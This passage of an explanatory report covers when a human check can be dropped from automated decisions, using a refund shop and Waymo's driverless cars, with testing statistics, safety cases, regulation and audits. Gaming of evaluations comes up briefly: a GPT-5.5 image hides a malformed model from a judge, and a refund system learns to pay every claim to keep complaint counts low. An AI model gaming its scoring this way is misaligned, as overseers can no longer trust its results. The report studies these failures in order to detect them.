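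A simulation can be wrong about how the world responds. When a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, sometimes including how other drivers would have reacted. The result depends on how the researchers model those drivers. A shop that refuses a refund may likewise never learn whether the claim was genuine, because the customer can leave without proving it.

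Testers can also choose hard cases deliberately. Suppose unusual requests make up 5% of the total. If the system gets all 1,000 unusual requests in a test right, its error rate on such requests is probably below 0.3%, which adds at most 0.015 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample would need about 20,000 requests to include 1,000 unusual ones.

For $5,000 decisions, however, the ordinary requests could then add only another 0.007 points, and showing this would take about 39,000 clean cases. For a shop with no existing record, that is more work than testing 13,500 random requests. Choosing hard cases saves effort only if the shop already has a long record on ordinary ones, which it can build up while staff are still checking. The shop also has to know which cases are hard, because if the worst errors are on requests that look routine, the extra testing covers the wrong requests.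 Testers must also reweight the results, since a test made up half of unusual requests gives them ten times their real share.

Near misses also give early information because they happen more often than accidents. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's California test data, in which human drivers took over 528 times. They fitted eight models of how reliability grows as developers fix faults, measured the bias in each model's past predictions, and corrected for it. After the correction, several models whose predictions had differed put the next takeover at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles away.

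Such a forecast is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may come to trust it and fail to take over when necessary. This lowers the count of takeovers but makes the car more dangerous. Rewarding a company for a low count also gives it a reason to discourage takeovers. The same could happen in the refund shop if managers judged the system by how often staff overruled it.

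### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same request can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Testing each request once may therefore reveal no failures even though some of the requests are risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured how likely each request was to produce the harmful answer. They then used the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest requests would be in a much larger set.

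For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 refund requests has a 0.1% chance of a disastrous decision, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. In powers of ten these are −3 and −2, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase:

| Requests | Exponent | Predicted chance of disaster on the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
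| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p), then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one was.

They tested it on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

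| What they forecast | Top-ten method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of harm on any one request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set level of risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is far too imprecise for deciding whether the shop's error rate is 1% or 3%. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. The top-ten method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it was less likely to give false reassurance. In a more realistic test that sampled full answers, it was right three times out of four about whether the riskiest request would produce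 harm more than half the time.

The method therefore works best as a warning. If the line predicts serious failures at 100,000 requests, a developer can look for them before launch. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because ten requests determine the whole line and another test set might give a different slope. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after launch would be like those in the test, which is unlikely once fraudsters adapt.

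### When a clean record is misleading

Every method so far depends on the tested system being the one in use, but developers keep changing it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the software version the claim covers, with some road testing for every version. This is necessary even when the trend is good because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the latest change may have made failures much more frequent, and a model fitted to past failures can't reflect that until another failure happens. For example, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a September 2025 software release.

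The refund shop could repeat its 13,500-case test after each update, but a car company can't drive 275 million miles for each release. Salako and Muhammad cite newer methods that let assessors reuse some evidence from the old version if they have reason to believe the new one is better. The shop also needs to know when an update has happened. If it rents its model, the supplier might change the model without anyone at the shop touching the system.

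When failures share a cause, a test covers fewer distinct problems than its size suggests. If 13,500 requests come from 135 faulty batches of goods, with 100 nearly identical complaints about each, the system has faced only about 135 different problems. If it makes no errors, the test supports an error rate below 2.2% rather than 0.022%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. Assessors can then examine how much their conclusion depends on assuming the tests are independent.

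The answer key can be wrong as well. Suppose the shop tests a system on 13,500 old requests and treats the employee's decisions as correct, but the employee got 1% of them wrong, or about 135. A perfect system would disagree with all 135 and appear to have an error rate 45 times the limit. Paying somebody to re-examine only the disagreements would cost little and would show that the perfect system was right. But if developers trained a system on the employee's past decisions, it might have learned to repeat the employee's mistakes. It could then match the key on every case while being wrong on 1% of them, so reviewers also have to check cases where the system and the key agree.

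A system may also score well by exploiting how it is scored. GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom, which hid a malformed 3D model, could have fooled a judge who looked only at the picture. In the refund shop, a manager might count a decision as wrong only when the customer complains. A system trained to keep that count low could learn to pay every claim, including the false ones. It would have no recorded errors after 13,500 cases, and scoring a million cases the same way would not reveal the problem. The shop would find it by having people decide a random sample of the requests without seeing the system's decisions.

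## Deciding when to remove the person

After a good test result, the refund shop can hand over the work in stages instead of stopping all review immediately. Each stage produces evidence that the previous one couldn't.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence for moving on | What should send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides every request, but only the employee's decision takes effect | With a check, it would cost less than the employee, and checkers can spot its usual mistakes | Nothing, since it can't do harm |
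| Everything checked | Proposes decisions that a person approves or corrects | Error rate below 2.2% on the requests it will decide alone | Mistakes that checkers can't spot |
| Alone on a narrow set | Decides small, familiar claims and passes on the rest | Error rate stays below the limit through a busy season and an update | Too many errors in an audit, or a new version of the model |
| Alone on a wider set | Takes on one more kind of request at a time | The same evidence for each new kind | The same, but only for the affected kind |

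In silent running, the employee doesn't see the system's answers, so those answers can't influence the employee's decisions. This works well for refunds, where each decision is independent of the others, but less well for driving, because a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choices. Waymo therefore also uses simulations in which other traffic reacts to its car. Silent running also can't show how people will respond to the system, since fraudsters have no reason to adapt until it pays out money.

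California writes similar stages into law. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. For cars, this is a weak test of safety, because a car that injured people five times as often as human drivers do would still have a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The state therefore also asks for a written argument that the car is safe.

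A company can also limit the harm from an undiscovered fault. When Waymo approves new software, it also decides how gradually to release it, in what conditions, and how many miles the fleet may drive in each city (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). The refund shop could likewise allow at most 1,000 unchecked decisions a day. If the error rate turned out to be 8%, the shop would lose $4,000 a day until someone noticed.

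Before the system launches, the shop should write down what would make it put people back on the task. A manager who has already given the staff other work will be reluctant to recall them. Going back is also possible only while the shop still has people who can do the job. Every new version should return to silent running for a while.

### Letting the system pass on hard cases

Suppose 70% of requests are ordinary, and the system gets 0.5% of those wrong and 10% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.35%, which is above the 2.2% limit for dropping the check. But its error rate on ordinary requests is well below the limit, so the shop can let the system decide those alone and have a person handle the rest.

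| Policy | Cost per request | Wrong decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check every request | $1.67 | 0.34% |
| Check nothing | $2.18 | 3.35% |
| Check only the hard 30% | $1.13 | 0.65% |
| Employee decides the hard 30% from scratch | $2.03 | 0.65% |

Checking only the hard requests costs a third less than checking every request, and the error rate is still below the employee's 1%. But the shop saves this money only if the system proposes a decision for the person to check. If the system hands over the hard requests without proposing a decision, the shop pays more than it would for checking every request.

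The system's confidence scores also have to separate hard requests from ordinary ones. If the scores were unrelated to difficulty, the 70% of requests with the highest scores would have the same 3.35% error rate as the rest. If the system were wrongly confident about half of the hard requests, the confident group would have an error rate of just under 2.2%. The shop can therefore tolerate fairly poor sorting when an error costs $50. When an error costs $5,000, even the 0.5% error rate on ordinary requests is more than 20 times the limit, so even perfect sorting between these two groups would not meet it.

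The usual measure of sorting is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A system with only two confidence levels that sorted the two groups perfectly would score 81%, while one with confidence scores unrelated to accuracy would score 50%. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models have improved at this only on some kinds of work, so the shop would need to test it on its own requests.

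The shop can't use this score to set the cut-off. Instead, it can choose a cut-off using one batch of requests, then measure the error rate above it on a fresh batch that people have decided independently. Using the same batch for both would make the system look better than it is, because the cut-off would partly fit chance patterns in that batch. The shop should also break down the results by kind of request. If 1% of the confident decisions concerned gift vouchers and the system got them all wrong, the error rate across all confident decisions would still be only about 1.5%.

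### What a supervised record hides

The easiest evidence to collect before removing a person is how often that person had to step in. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report how often safety drivers took over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these takeovers partly by what the "safe operation of the vehicle" requires, which is a matter of judgement. A company will report more of them if it tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble rather than wait, or if it tests downtown rather than on quiet suburban roads.

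Even the regulator, the California DMV, says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They also leave out simulation, testing in other states, and driving under a commercial permit. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the 2026 rules drop the takeover counts because the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

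Companies will instead report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking. The February proposal defined hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, while slowing by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Two people reading the same log should therefore get the same count. But this measure misses a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. Takeovers now count only if they follow a malfunction or degradation of the system, a change the industry asked for, so the data may not include cases where a driver corrects a bad decision by working software.

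People also miss errors, especially rare ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

People are worse at monitoring an automatic system when they have other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to do two flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Trained staff may do better than laboratory volunteers, though Uber's crash in Tempe shows that they can also stop watching.

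Poor checking can lead a shop to remove the person when it should improve the checking instead. Suppose the refund system gets 3% of requests wrong and tired checkers catch only half of those errors. The shop then records corrections on only 1.5% of requests, so the system appears to be within the 2.2% limit. Each check also costs $1 but saves only 75 cents on average. If the checkers caught 90% of the errors, each check would save $1.35 on average, which is more than it costs.

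The shop can measure how attentive its checkers are by planting known errors among the real decisions. Some airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help people notice the real ones. Another method is to keep part of the work in silent running.

### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For refunds, the main claim might be that the system can settle small, familiar requests without review. The shop would divide this into claims that it can support separately:

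- The system gets fewer than 2.2% of these requests wrong, as a blind sample shows.
- It recognises requests outside this group, as tests on unfamiliar kinds show.
- The shop will notice within a week if the system gets worse, because staff audit its decisions.
- Staff can take over at short notice, as a practice run shows.

Reviewers then look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. For example, the blind sample might have come entirely from the weeks after Christmas.

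UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, takes this approach. It first appeared in 2020, and its main author was Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's fatality data mentioned earlier. It lists hazards and topics that a developer must address or give reasons for leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment, but it sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. The developer must also choose indicators for checking whether the claims still hold once the product is in use.

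Waymo's published process for approving a release has twelve criteria. Several cover how the car drives, including its predicted crash rate, its compliance with traffic rules, and how often it stops improperly or gets stranded. Others cover the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the hazards and are resolving known problems on time. An expert responsible for each assessment method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. A separate team writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in the process. No single criterion automatically takes priority, though Favarò and colleagues say individual events have blocked or restricted deployments.

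Waymo doesn't publish the targets a release must meet, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a release passed easily or barely. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show a car is ready. The criteria already covered traffic rules and stranded cars before Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and, during the San Francisco power cut, blocked junctions. A safety case can therefore cover the right topic and still miss the particular way a system will fail.

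### Average, careful or never unreasonable

The main claim in a safety case also depends on what counts as safe enough. Suppose the refund shop's employee gets 1% of requests wrong, a careful senior colleague gets 0.4% wrong, and the system gets 0.6% wrong. The system meets the standard of an average person but not that of a careful expert. Suppose also that it refuses every request from the executor of a dead customer, and that such requests are one in 10,000. Correcting this would lower the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but the shop could hardly defend refusing them all.

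| Standard | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the average person | Companies can compare it with existing accident records | The average includes drunk, tired and careless people |
| As good as a careful expert | Excludes the worst human behaviour | Accident records don't identify the careful people, so someone has to model them |
| No unreasonable risk in any situation | Catches serious failures that an average hides | Someone has to list the situations and decide what is reasonable |

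Waymo evaluates its driving system in three ways. It compares the system's crash rate with that of ordinary drivers, compares its reactions in simulated conflicts with those of a modelled sober driver who is watching the danger, and examines individual situations. Favarò and colleagues argue that a safe system needs both good average results and good behaviour in single events.

The standards can still conflict. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 840 fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had. Regulators would have given up that benefit if they had kept every car off the road until it could handle every situation. Limiting the conditions in which a system operates can often resolve the conflict. The Austin school district, for example, asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times.

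### What regulators require in 2026

Regulators of driverless cars mostly ask for an argument, rather than numerical targets like those for the eye-screening system IDx-DR.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. A car must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Its maker needs an audited safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and a plan to monitor the cars after release. The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

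The rules aren't all in force yet. The regulation on approving vehicles will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation, which will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. Even then, it won't automatically let a driverless car onto public roads, because individual countries issue the approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

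Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the standards above. It requires safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to ensure that the vehicles improve road safety overall. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

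The United States has no federal approval step for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. In January 2026 the American representative at the UN talks said the country planned to publish a parallel version of the UN rules for public comment.

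California's rules are stricter than the federal ones but still rely heavily on the company. Applicants must describe their safety case and how the evidence supports it, but they don't have to submit all the evidence, which the department says may be too technical and voluminous. The state has more power after approval. Police can cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law, and the department can limit the size of its fleet or where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. These limits let the state return a service to an earlier stage without closing it.

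### People who help from a distance

Other people still help with the driving after the driver is removed. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but don't steer them. However, The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a special US team can move a stopped car after a crash or safety incident.

Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The staff work about 11,800 hours a week in total, while the cars drive more than four million miles. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, this is about one hour of remote work for every 23 hours of driving, even if the staff are never idle. The figure leaves out people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars, but it shows that remote workers aren't driving the fleet.

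*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an investigation of seven self-driving car companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. Markey is a critic of the industry, but his findings come mostly from the companies' own answers. Half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local driving licence. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car in the January school-bus incident in Austin had followed such advice.

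The companies also mean different things by remote help. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, says in a letter released by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its staff can only advise. Delay matters more when staff are driving than when they are answering a question. Markey's investigation cites research showing that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla didn't disclose its delay.

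Whether a driverless car counts as unsupervised depends on who notices a problem. A car is supervised if a person watches it and intervenes when it makes a mistake. If it drives alone and requests help in uncertain situations, it is unsupervised the rest of the time, and its safety then depends on detecting when it needs help. A car that can always stop safely without help may still need people to finish its trips. A forecast about driverless cars should therefore set a limit on how often people may help, but nobody could check the outcome until companies publish how often they do.

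### Watching the system after release

Once the refund system decides requests alone, most of its mistakes go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A small random audit may be enough. If the shop receives a million requests a year and the system decides 70% of them alone, staff could re-decide 2% of those without seeing the system's answers. That is about 270 requests a week. At $4 each, the audit adds about 8 cents to the cost of each unchecked decision, plus a little for a second person to settle any disagreement.

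Suppose the shop investigates whenever an audit finds at least five errors in a week. The table shows how often that would happen.

| True error rate | Expected errors found in a week | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 1% |
| 2.2% | 5.9 | 70% |
| 5% | 13.4 | over 99% |

A system working as intended would cause a false alarm about once every year and a half, while a serious decline would almost certainly show up within a week. After an alarm, the shop could check every decision again until it found the cause.

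An organisation should also track the share of requests the system passes to staff. If that share suddenly fell from 30% to 20%, the system might have improved or become overconfident. If it rose, staff could face a queue like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

Software can help choose which decisions people review. Waymo has built what it calls a critic, an AI system that reviews the millions of miles its cars drive each week and flags poor driving for engineers. The critic can cover far more than a random audit, but it may miss the same mistakes as the driving system if both learned from similar data. Some of the audit should therefore remain random, so that people also examine decisions the software didn't flag.

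Random audits work much less well when the shop can tolerate only very rare errors. If a system were exactly at the error limit for $5,000 decisions, the audit would find about one error every 17 weeks, so the shop could lose a great deal before it noticed that the rate had doubled. The shop would need to audit far more decisions, starting with the largest claims and the newest kinds of request, and at some point the auditing would cost as much as keeping the check.
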